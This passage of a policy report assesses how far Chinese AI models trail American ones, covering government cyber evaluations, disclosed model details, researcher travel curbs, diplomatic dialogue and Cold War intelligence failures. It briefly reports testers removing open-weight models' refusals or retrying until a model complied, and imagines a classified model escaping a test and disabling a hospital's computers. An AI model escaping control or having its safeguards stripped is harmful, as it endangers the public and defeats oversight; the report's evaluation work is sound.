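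The measured lag also depends on which fields are tested. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine, so it may have counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together. By July, CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning from its overall measure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated Z.ai's June model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, so the lag had apparently fallen from eight months to six. Yet GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within three points of each other on every software, science and mathematics test, and GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only in hacking. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from the change of tests.

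### Kimi K3 and the cyber tests

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights, so it shows what two well-equipped government bodies can learn about a Chinese model before they can download it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) covers only K3's cyber abilities, and uses a reduced set of tests because of how the model was hosted. K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, and has a wider margin of error than any other model's.

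In each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, the model gets a known flaw in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Leading American models scored 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

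The testers also ran K3 on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a complete success is weak evidence that a model could break into well-guarded targets. When UK AISI / CAISI updated their page on 12 August, two weeks after the weights came out, it still covered only cyber.

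UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also measures the lag itself. It puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro 4 to 7 months behind closed frontier models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try to get their best possible performance.

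UK AISI warned that these results could not predict whether open models would match the big jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April. The open model GLM-5.3 came close in August. It produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts in Anthropic's own tests, compared with 14 percent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems in cyber ability. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that nobody should still assume a safe six-month lead there.

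In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's account of its tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) stress how weak the model's safeguards are. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in how people see free Chinese models, but the similar estimate from NIST makes the finding about the model's capability hard to dismiss.

### Why the estimates disagree

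| Source | Chinese model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four fields together | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | About 4 months |

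Opinions about K3 varied even more. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The commentator thezvi estimated the gap at four months or more in *On Kimi K3*, with six months as his best guess.

Much of this comes from uneven abilities. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 took first place in a ranking where people vote on which model builds the better web page. In tests by the research group Epoch AI, K3 scored about 39 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some American models score close to 90. The lag therefore looks much longer in mathematics than in web design, where there is almost none.

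Epoch also combines many benchmarks into one index. thezvi notes that K3's preliminary and unofficial score on it lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which counts against a sudden leap. K3 was the largest open model so far, and its gains are roughly what one would expect from its size. He adds that K3's published scores all come from its highest effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than rival models use on similar tests.

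Analysts also differ on which American models to count. CAISI's figure for V4 Pro compares publicly available models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected security teams at first, and it scored 57 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July tests, compared with 38 percent for Opus 4.8, a model on general sale. Including Mythos Preview makes China look further behind. Lags measured in months are also hard to compare over time, because a six-month lag represents a larger gap when American models improve faster. K3 may be fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but according to thezvi, each month now contains more progress.

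### What testers can do with the weights

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran it on cloud servers under its own control. It sent nothing to Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not see the questions or prepare for them. If testers had to use a paid account on a developer's service, the company would very likely notice, since ten runs of "The Last Ones" at up to 100 million tokens each can add up to a billion tokens of simulated intrusion. The developer could also copy any private tests sent to its server and train its next model on them, so a benchmark like PortBench stays uncontaminated only as long as testers can run the models themselves.

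Weights also help testers distinguish a model that can't do something from one that refuses. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models without the outer layer of safeguards. A Chinese company that sold only paid access would have no reason to give CAISI such a version. Testers who have the weights can remove the refusals themselves, which the House Homeland Security Committee says costs a few thousand dollars of computing. UK AISI rarely needed to do this. When V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers tried again until it complied.

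The files also show how a model is built. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 93 attention layers and 896 "experts", small sub-networks from which the model picks 16 for each token. It gives the dimensions of each expert as 3,584 by 3,072. If an expert consists of three matrices of that size, as is usual in this design, it has about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers (one layer has none), the total is about 2.7 trillion, close to the 2.8 trillion that Moonshot announced. The 16 experts chosen in each layer add up to about 49 billion parameters used for each token, not counting the parts that are always active.

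That helps in estimating training compute. At six operations per active parameter per token, those experts alone would need about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP for every trillion tokens of training text. But NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists the amount of training data as undisclosed. If it was 20 trillion tokens, the experts took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and if it was 60 trillion, three times as much. Somebody who could only pay to use K3, and had no description of its design, would know neither the number of active parameters nor the amount of training data.

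Downloaded copies also last, so testers who invent a better method in 2027 will still be able to try it on K3.

### If foreigners lose access

If Beijing let Chinese customers use a new model but kept foreigners out, foreign analysts would still have the developer's published scores, the comparisons that Chinese users post, and whatever a visitor or partner in China could try out. They could also correct the published scores for past exaggeration. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro implied a lag of two months, but CAISI found a lag of eight, so an analyst might add six months to the lag that the next company claims.

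That correction would soon become unreliable. It rests on one model from one company, and nobody could check whether the next developer exaggerated as much. A developer that no longer needed foreign customers might also stop exaggerating, and a government that wanted to surprise its rivals would prefer it to understate its results. Posts by Chinese users would be harder to fake in bulk. They could show that a model was good at office work or programming, but few customers would publish the model's success rate at breaking into networks.

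If the state classified the model, outsiders would lose even this limited evidence. Analysts could keep testing the last model China had released, and since Chinese laboratories would presumably not get worse, the results would show the minimum they could do, but not the maximum.

### Models that never leave the company

Outsiders already miss some of China's progress, because every test described so far used a model that its developer had chosen to release, and developers always have newer ones. When CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, Z.ai was five weeks from announcing GLM-5.3 and must have been well into developing it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai then held back the weights for another two weeks to strengthen the safety controls. Such a delay adds two weeks to the lag that analysts measure from release dates,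 even though the model is no weaker. American laboratories also hold models back, so outsiders do not know the lag between the two countries' best internal models.

In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quoted Alex Stamos, a former security leader at Facebook, as saying, "It is quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good." He called it arrogant to assume that Americans have the best technology just because they are American. He is right that it is possible, since tests of released models would give the same results whether or not a Beijing laboratory had a better one. For the same reason, those results are not evidence that a better model exists, and the article contains no other evidence for it.

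In the same article, Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, replied that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data that a frontier model needs. His point about chips is the stronger one. A secret model far better than K3 would probably need far more computing power, and Chinese companies already complain that they have too little for their public models. But a government could pool these companies' chips so that one project had plenty. A secret model with a few hundred users would also need very few chips to answer questions, leaving more for training.

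The companies' frequent releases are further evidence against a large hidden lead. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. A company that releases models this often may be withholding its next version, but it is unlikely to withhold one that is years ahead while it competes for customers and investors. This reasoning does not apply to a military laboratory, which has no customers and has never released anything.

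### How uncertainty grows without new tests

If the releases stopped, analysts would have to work forward from the last measurement. The following calculation is illustrative. Let *r* be the pace of Chinese progress relative to American progress, so that *r* = 1 means equal speed and *r* = 0.5 means half. In *t* months the Americans advance by *t* months and the Chinese by *r* × *t* months of American progress. The lag is then

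starting lag + (1 − *r*) × *t*.

If the program started 8 months behind, the lag CAISI found for V4 Pro, it could be anywhere from 17 months behind to 1 month ahead after a year and a half.

| Months without data | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 behind | 8 behind | 8 behind |
| 6 | 11 behind | 8 behind | 5 behind |
| 12 | 14 behind | 8 behind | 2 behind |
| 18 | 17 behind | 8 behind | 1 ahead |
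| 24 | 20 behind | 8 behind | 4 ahead |

The distance between the outer columns grows by one month every month. Suppose the true pace stays at *r* = 1, so Chinese laboratories carry on as before and the real lag stays at 8 months. Even so, after 18 months the outsiders' range is 18 months wide and includes a Chinese lead, the case worst-case planners would prepare for.

Disagreement about the starting lag widens the range further. If China could be 4 to 8 months behind when the program closes, then after 18 months it could be anywhere from 17 months behind to 5 months ahead. At *r* = 1.5, China would catch up in 16 months if it started 8 months behind, and in 8 months if it started 4 months behind.

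Past measurements roughly indicate which values of *r* are reasonable. UK AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 within about a year. The midpoint moved from 8 months to 5.5, which corresponds to an *r* of roughly 1.2. At that pace, a lag of 8 months would shrink to a little over 4 in a year and a half. But secrecy could change the pace. Pooled chips might raise it, and the loss of outside developers and foreign ideas might lower it.

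Analysts could also make the opposite mistake by continuing to judge China by its last public model. That model doesn't improve, so its *r* is zero. K3 was third in the world in July in rankings by the American benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but had fallen to ninth by September as newer models appeared, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. After 18 months without a new public model, a model that started 8 months behind would be 26 months behind. Analysts who treated the old model's gap as China's could badly underestimate Chinese capability.

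Even one new test would help a great deal. If outsiders could test the best Chinese model in month 12 and found it still 8 months behind, their range for month 18 would be 5 to 11 months behind and would no longer include a Chinese lead.

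## Publications, travel and expert dialogue as sources of knowledge

If outsiders could no longer test new Chinese models, they would depend more on what Chinese researchers write and say. The state can cut off both, and since 2025 Beijing has tightened its control over where leading researchers may travel.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

The best-documented case is the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which DeepSeek published with its V3 model in December 2024. It says that the model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It also says that the main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same computing speed but slower links between chips.

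DeepSeek's published figures let a reader check whether its account is consistent. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, roughly a third of the chip's full speed, which is normal for a large training run. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the chip time, its chips would have had to run faster than they physically can. However, a developer could still pass this check by understating the training text and the chip time in the same proportion.

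The report also explains how DeepSeek coped with the slower links. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, and the report lists their requests to chip designers. An American official could learn from this which part of the export controls took DeepSeek the most effort to deal with.

DeepSeek did not say how many chips it owned. It put the cost of the training at $5.6 million and noted that this left out earlier research and experiments. A month later the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, about 24 times the number in DeepSeek's report. Both figures could be right, since the report counted only the chips used for a single training run. The company-wide total matters more for judging the scale of a national program, but no paper gave it.

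Outside referees can get developers to disclose more, but a classified project would have no such referees. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on it that September. In the accompanying material, DeepSeek said R1's additional training cost $294,000 and acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip that Washington had barred from China.

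### Signs that publication is drying up

DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1 name the contributors and mark those who have left with an asterisk. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution used the author lists of five DeepSeek papers to trace careers, and found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers had never studied or worked outside China. Analysts could also use such lists to notice when researchers stop appearing in them, which is a warning sign but can have ordinary causes.

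| Sign | Ordinary cause | What would point to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authors | Staff join a rival or found a company | A whole team of specialists vanishes and appears nowhere else |
| Delayed papers | Peer review, or a commercial head start | Several laboratories delay papers on the same subject |
| Thinner reports | Fear of copying or of lawsuits over training data | Companies with different business models omit the same facts |

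Missing authors are probably the most useful of these signs. People who change jobs soon turn up on another company's papers, whereas researchers who moved into classified posts under the State Secrets Law would not. But an absence takes time to confirm. If a laboratory publishes one major report a year, outsiders might wait a year to see that a name was gone, and another to be fairly sure that it had not reappeared elsewhere. The gap in the physics journals of the 1940s was visible partly because nobody filled it, but a state that knew foreigners were counting names could keep a few famous ones on harmless papers.

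Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on the openness of Chinese laboratories is mixed. In January 2026 DeepSeek expanded its original R1 paper from 22 pages to 86. Moonshot, however, seems to have become less open about its training data. Its 2025 report on Kimi K2 gave the amount of training text, 15.5 trillion tokens, which allowed readers to calculate that training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The amount for Kimi K3 is undisclosed, according to Nvidia's description of the model. One omission by one company does not establish a trend, and Moonshot had a commercial reason for it, because K3 was competing with the best American models. No public data series appears to track authors, delays and omissions across the main Chinese laboratories. Starting one now would take few resources and would record a baseline while publication is still normal.

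### Travel controls

The first reported step stopped short of an outright travel ban. In early March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were warning leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States unless a trip was essential. Officials feared that travellers would leak information, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, and that the American authorities might detain an executive to put pressure on Beijing, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

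Around the same time, insiders said that DeepSeek employees who worked on models had to hand in their passports. It was unclear whether the company or the state had ordered this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. Who gave the order matters, because a company afraid of losing staff to rivals might take passports without being told to by the state.

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that a much broader rule now required leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad. The Straits Times carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Previously, some engineers only had to tell the authorities about their plans. State-owned companies have long held the passports of senior executives, but it is unusual for Beijing to extend such limits to private firms. Officials were choosing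 people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, who could not say how many people the rule would cover.

In September, Bloomberg's sources said that some founders and executives now also needed approval for their spouses and children to travel, even on short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) notes that families of nuclear scientists and other key state personnel already faced similar limits.

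Two other measures rest on published rules. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) describes outbound investment regulations that, since 1 July 2026, have restricted sending technical staff abroad, or giving technical guidance across borders, in relation to prohibited exports. If the draft export catalogue became final, these regulations could stop engineers from explaining a banned technology to foreigners, even if they took no files with them. Since 15 September the government has also been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if it considers them a danger to "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that outsiders won't learn how broadly officials interpret this phrase until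 officials apply it.

Exit bans certainly exist, but the evidence for an approval list for AI staff comes from anonymous accounts. The accounts are plausible because they fit the published rules and China's treatment of other strategic scientists, but the two Bloomberg reports don't independently confirm each other. An approval list also wouldn't show that a secret program exists, since a government worried about losing technology and people would want one anyway. Beijing already had that worry. In April 2026 it told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-born AI company, and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving the country (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Still, officials who have listed the country's most important AI researchers have done some of the preparation for a mobilized program.

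The immediate effect is that outsiders meet a biased sample of Chinese scientists. Those they meet at a conference in Singapore may be the ones officials judged safe to send or not important enough to stop. Foreigners can still visit China, but their hosts there have more say over whom they meet.

### How Track II dialogue works

Participants in Track II meetings are mostly scholars, scientists and retired officials. They can try out ideas that a serving diplomat could not mention without seeming to make an offer. They usually agree not to attribute remarks to individuals, and they exchange draft papers, definitions and reactions to imagined crises. Afterwards they brief officials at home. Chinese participants often do this through internal reports from universities and policy institutes.

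The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Each of the first four meetings produced a public statement.

| Date and place | What the signatories called for |
|---|---|
| October 2023, Ditchley Park, England | Developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety; governments register the most capable models |
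| March 2024, Beijing | Red lines on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
| September 2024, Venice | States prepare together for AI emergencies and fund research on verification |
| July 2025, Shanghai | Developers demonstrate safety before deployment; states agree on red lines that others can verify |

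These statements are good evidence that eminent Chinese scientists take the loss of human control seriously and can say so in public, but they don't bind anyone, so they show little about what Chinese laboratories do.

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has worked more closely with former officials. It began in 2019 under John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Its members discussed human supervision of AI weapons and targets that such weapons should never attack, and the two institutions later published a joint glossary of AI terms. A glossary is useful because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so two delegations can agree on a sentence but understand it differently.

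In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The unofficial talks had discussed similar questions for years, and their participants had access to both governments. The talks probably had some influence, though the officials could have reached so simple a principle without them.

### What visitors learned in Shanghai

At the July 2026 World AI Conference, laboratory leaders told Alvin Graylin that they felt no government pressure to stop publishing their model weights. This should reassure an analyst only to the extent that they would have said something different if Beijing had been planning to make them stop.

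An analyst might think there is a 30 percent chance of such a plan and expect leaders to deny pressure 95 percent of the time if no plan exists. If leaders would usually know of a plan and admit it, denying pressure only 20 percent of the time, a denial lowers the estimate to about 8 percent. If most of them would not know, or would repeat the official line, they might deny pressure 80 percent of the time even with a plan in place, and a denial lowers the estimate only to about 27 percent. These numbers are invented, but a classified plan would be much more like the second case. An admission of pressure would be far stronger evidence than a denial, because it carries risk for the speaker.

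The later record partly supports what the leaders said. The Commerce Ministry had been consulting companies about export rules, but the October draft made licences for open release automatic. The leaders may have been telling the truth about pressure while leaving out the consultations. A visitor might have learned more by asking whether officials were discussing any new rules, instead of whether they were pressing for closure.

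Other remarks deserve more weight because several people volunteered them or because outside facts support them. Graylin and colleagues report that practitioners repeatedly placed Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. These people had a motive to exaggerate, since many wanted Washington to relax its controls, but companies go to considerable trouble to rent Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests that they believe it too. Several contacts also raised, without prompting, the idea of an international standard for testing AI safety, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others doubted that the United States would keep any agreement it signed, a view that outsiders could not learn from satellite images of cooling units on a roof.

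Contact can also correct a foreigner's understanding of the purpose of Chinese AI work. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories treat AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work", and as one long-term goal among several. His contacts said that developers mostly treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, saw more change, with Chinese institutes now building serious tests for frontier models. Both accounts could be right if the institutes are moving faster than the companies, but what visitors learn also depends heavily on whom they meet.

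Some meetings yield almost nothing of this kind. In November 2026, American party figures, strategists and business people went to Beijing for a dialogue between the two countries' political parties. Foreign Minister Wang Yi received them and made an appeal they could have read in a Chinese newspaper, calling for more cooperation on AI (VOV, *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI*, 2026).

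### The Pugwash meetings

Scientists have talked across a much more closed border before. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including three from the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The meetings became a regular conference. The Soviet authorities chose which of their scientists could attend, and those delegates knew what they were allowed to say. Western participants still got to know physicists who advised the Soviet leadership.

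These contacts between scientists could quickly bring an idea to national leaders. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests. By December Khrushchev was offering Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside, but left underground tests legal.

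Historians also credit Pugwash with helping to change Soviet thinking about missile defence. American scientists argued through the 1960s that missile defences would push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders at first found it absurd to call a defensive weapon dangerous, yet in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting such defences. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces the scientists' discussions and argues that they mattered. However, the cost of missile defence and the poor performance of the early systems might have persuaded Moscow anyway.

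Pugwash worked best when both governments already had an interest in an agreement and needed a technical idea or a way to understand each other's reasoning. It did not work as a way to discover secret weapons. Its members discussed biological weapons at length without exposing the large program the Soviet Union was hiding.

The comparison probably overstates what AI scientists could achieve. Soviet physicists who attended Pugwash had often earned their leaders' respect through earlier weapons work. In China, young companies hold much of the frontier knowledge, and the senior academics who attend dialogues may already know little about the newest models. If the state classified those models, the academics would know even less, and the engineers who understood them would be the least likely to get permission to travel.

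### The official US–China channel

The two governments also talk directly about AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led what China's Commerce Ministry called the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts together, and they are almost identical except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

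InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, pointed out that neither the US nor China had said which incidents would justify using their AI incident channel or what information they would share. Triolo thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

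On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. It reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control. The presidents announced no major breakthrough.

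The next session was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report from the week before. Neither government appears to have published an account of that session. The public record of the new dialogue therefore contains one completed round, a promised alert system and a principle about military decisions that the two sides describe differently.

If China made its program secret, regular talks between officials could replace a little of what outsiders had lost. The officials would learn something about each other's fears. An exchange of testing methods might show how seriously Chinese evaluators take loss of control, even if they never named the models they tested. Serving officials can also commit their government, which Track II delegates cannot do.

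The channel could not replace the tests of released models or the open papers, because Beijing would decide what to send through it and Washington would have no way to check. Treaty rights to interview staff or protect whistleblowers would go further, but the two governments have announced no such rights. Even an honest alert would expose something about a secret program. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from Beijing, is now classified, and during a test it escapes and disables an American hospital's computers. Beijing could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack, which might prevent retaliation but would reveal that it had a model capable of the break-in. If Beijing stayed silent, American officials would have to guess whether the break-in was accidental or deliberate.

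Either government could also stop answering the other. The US and Chinese militaries have held talks on safety at sea and in the air under an agreement signed in 1998. China broke off several military exchanges after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and these talks did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A political crisis therefore closed the forum for preventing accidents for 20 months, even though accidents are most dangerous during such crises.

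## Past programs that were closed to outside view

If Beijing classified its best models and kept their developers in the country, foreign governments would have to estimate what they could no longer see. They have done this with other closed programs, and in some cases later disclosures show how far off they were. In the late 1950s Americans thought the Soviet Union had many more missiles than it did, and in the 1980s they missed most of its work on biological weapons. Two recent Chinese cases, in supercomputing and chipmaking, are closer to AI, but outsiders still lack the full facts about either.

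### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had flown an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. U.S. Air Force intelligence soon forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs for 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, but the Soviets had deployed only two by the end of that year.

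American analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests, because they could track launches and pick up the rockets' radio signals. They had almost no evidence about whether the Soviets were deploying missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter declassified in 2011, recounts how analysts partly relied on Soviet boasts instead. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact.

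A panel of missile experts made better use of the tests. It had expected the Soviets to have launched 30 to 40 ICBMs by August 1959, but they had launched only 25. The panel concluded that Moscow was working at a deliberate pace and had no crash program. The next major estimate adopted that view. Analysts had no launch sites to count, so they forecast the number of missiles from factory output, assuming that one plant was making missiles for the low forecast and two for the high. Parkinson and Potter compare these forecasts with the number of launchers that later analysis established.

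| Middle of | Launchers the Soviets had | Air Force forecast | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The joint forecast was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 but only four to five times too high for mid-1963, because the Soviet force was growing by then.

The analysts had misjudged Soviet intent. Moscow had decided to deploy only a few of its first ICBM, the SS-6, but the Americans assumed that it would deploy the missile widely because the Soviets kept testing it. The SS-6 was huge and ran on supercooled fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long, which made it a good space rocket but an awkward weapon. The Soviets were already developing smaller missiles to replace it.

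The change in pace also caused a political fight. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, said in January 1960 that there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Suspicious senators questioned the CIA's director for hours about the new method. A worst-case planner would want the old method, but the new one produced estimates closer to the truth, though they were still far too high.

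By April 1960 the agencies had examined about 95 suspected launch sites. They had confirmed only the known test range and rated four others as possible. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, thought the lack of other confirmed sites was evidence against a large Soviet missile force. Using what American contractors knew about deploying missiles, he estimated that such a force would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, which somebody should have noticed. The Air Force replied that American U-2 spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

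A rough calculation shows what each side had right. Suppose the photographs cover a fraction *c* of the places where missiles could be, and the Soviets have *n* separate sites, placed without regard to where the planes fly. The chance that the photographs miss every site is

(1 − *c*)^*n*.

If *c* is 20 percent, the chance of missing a single site is 80 percent. The chance of missing every site is about 11 percent for ten sites and about 0.1 percent for thirty. Even poor coverage should therefore have revealed part of a large force, though it could easily have missed a few missiles. The Air Force's best answer would have been that the Soviets tracked the flights by radar and could build where the planes had not gone.

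More analysis did not settle the dispute. The August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The Army and Navy forecast 200 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963, the CIA's director 400 and the Air Force 700. Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissents served each service's short-term interests. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and made better forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. The Americans' assumptions therefore probably mattered as much as their lack of data.

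The search for better evidence was also risky. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers as he flew a U-2 towards suspected missile sites, and the flights over Soviet territory ended. Three months later an American satellite program called Corona returned its first usable film, with pictures that were coarser than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, said that the missile gap was a hoax. Analysts did not rely on his word alone, but it made them more willing to believe that there were no missiles in places where the photographs showed none.

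By September 1961 satellite photographs had identified two missile complexes, and the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to the end of the year, when a satellite mission showed that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not filled with missiles.

The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) argues that the official estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It puts more blame on the shock of the Soviet space launches and on public comparisons between estimated Soviet forces and planned American ones. The agency was defending its own work, but its claim about the estimates is reasonable, since Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe in missiles he did not have. Officials in a closed Chinese program could bluff in the same way, claiming almost anything about a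 model that foreigners could not test.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty, which took effect in March 1975, forbids states to develop or produce weapons based on living organisms or their toxins. Between those dates, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, an organisation that developed such weapons while posing as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a massive expansion of the Soviet effort at the time of the signing and calls the program by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

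Western governments did have a warning in spring 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology institute. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory and accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. When Soviet doctors repeated this explanation on a visit to the United States in 1988, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading supporter of the treaty, found it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

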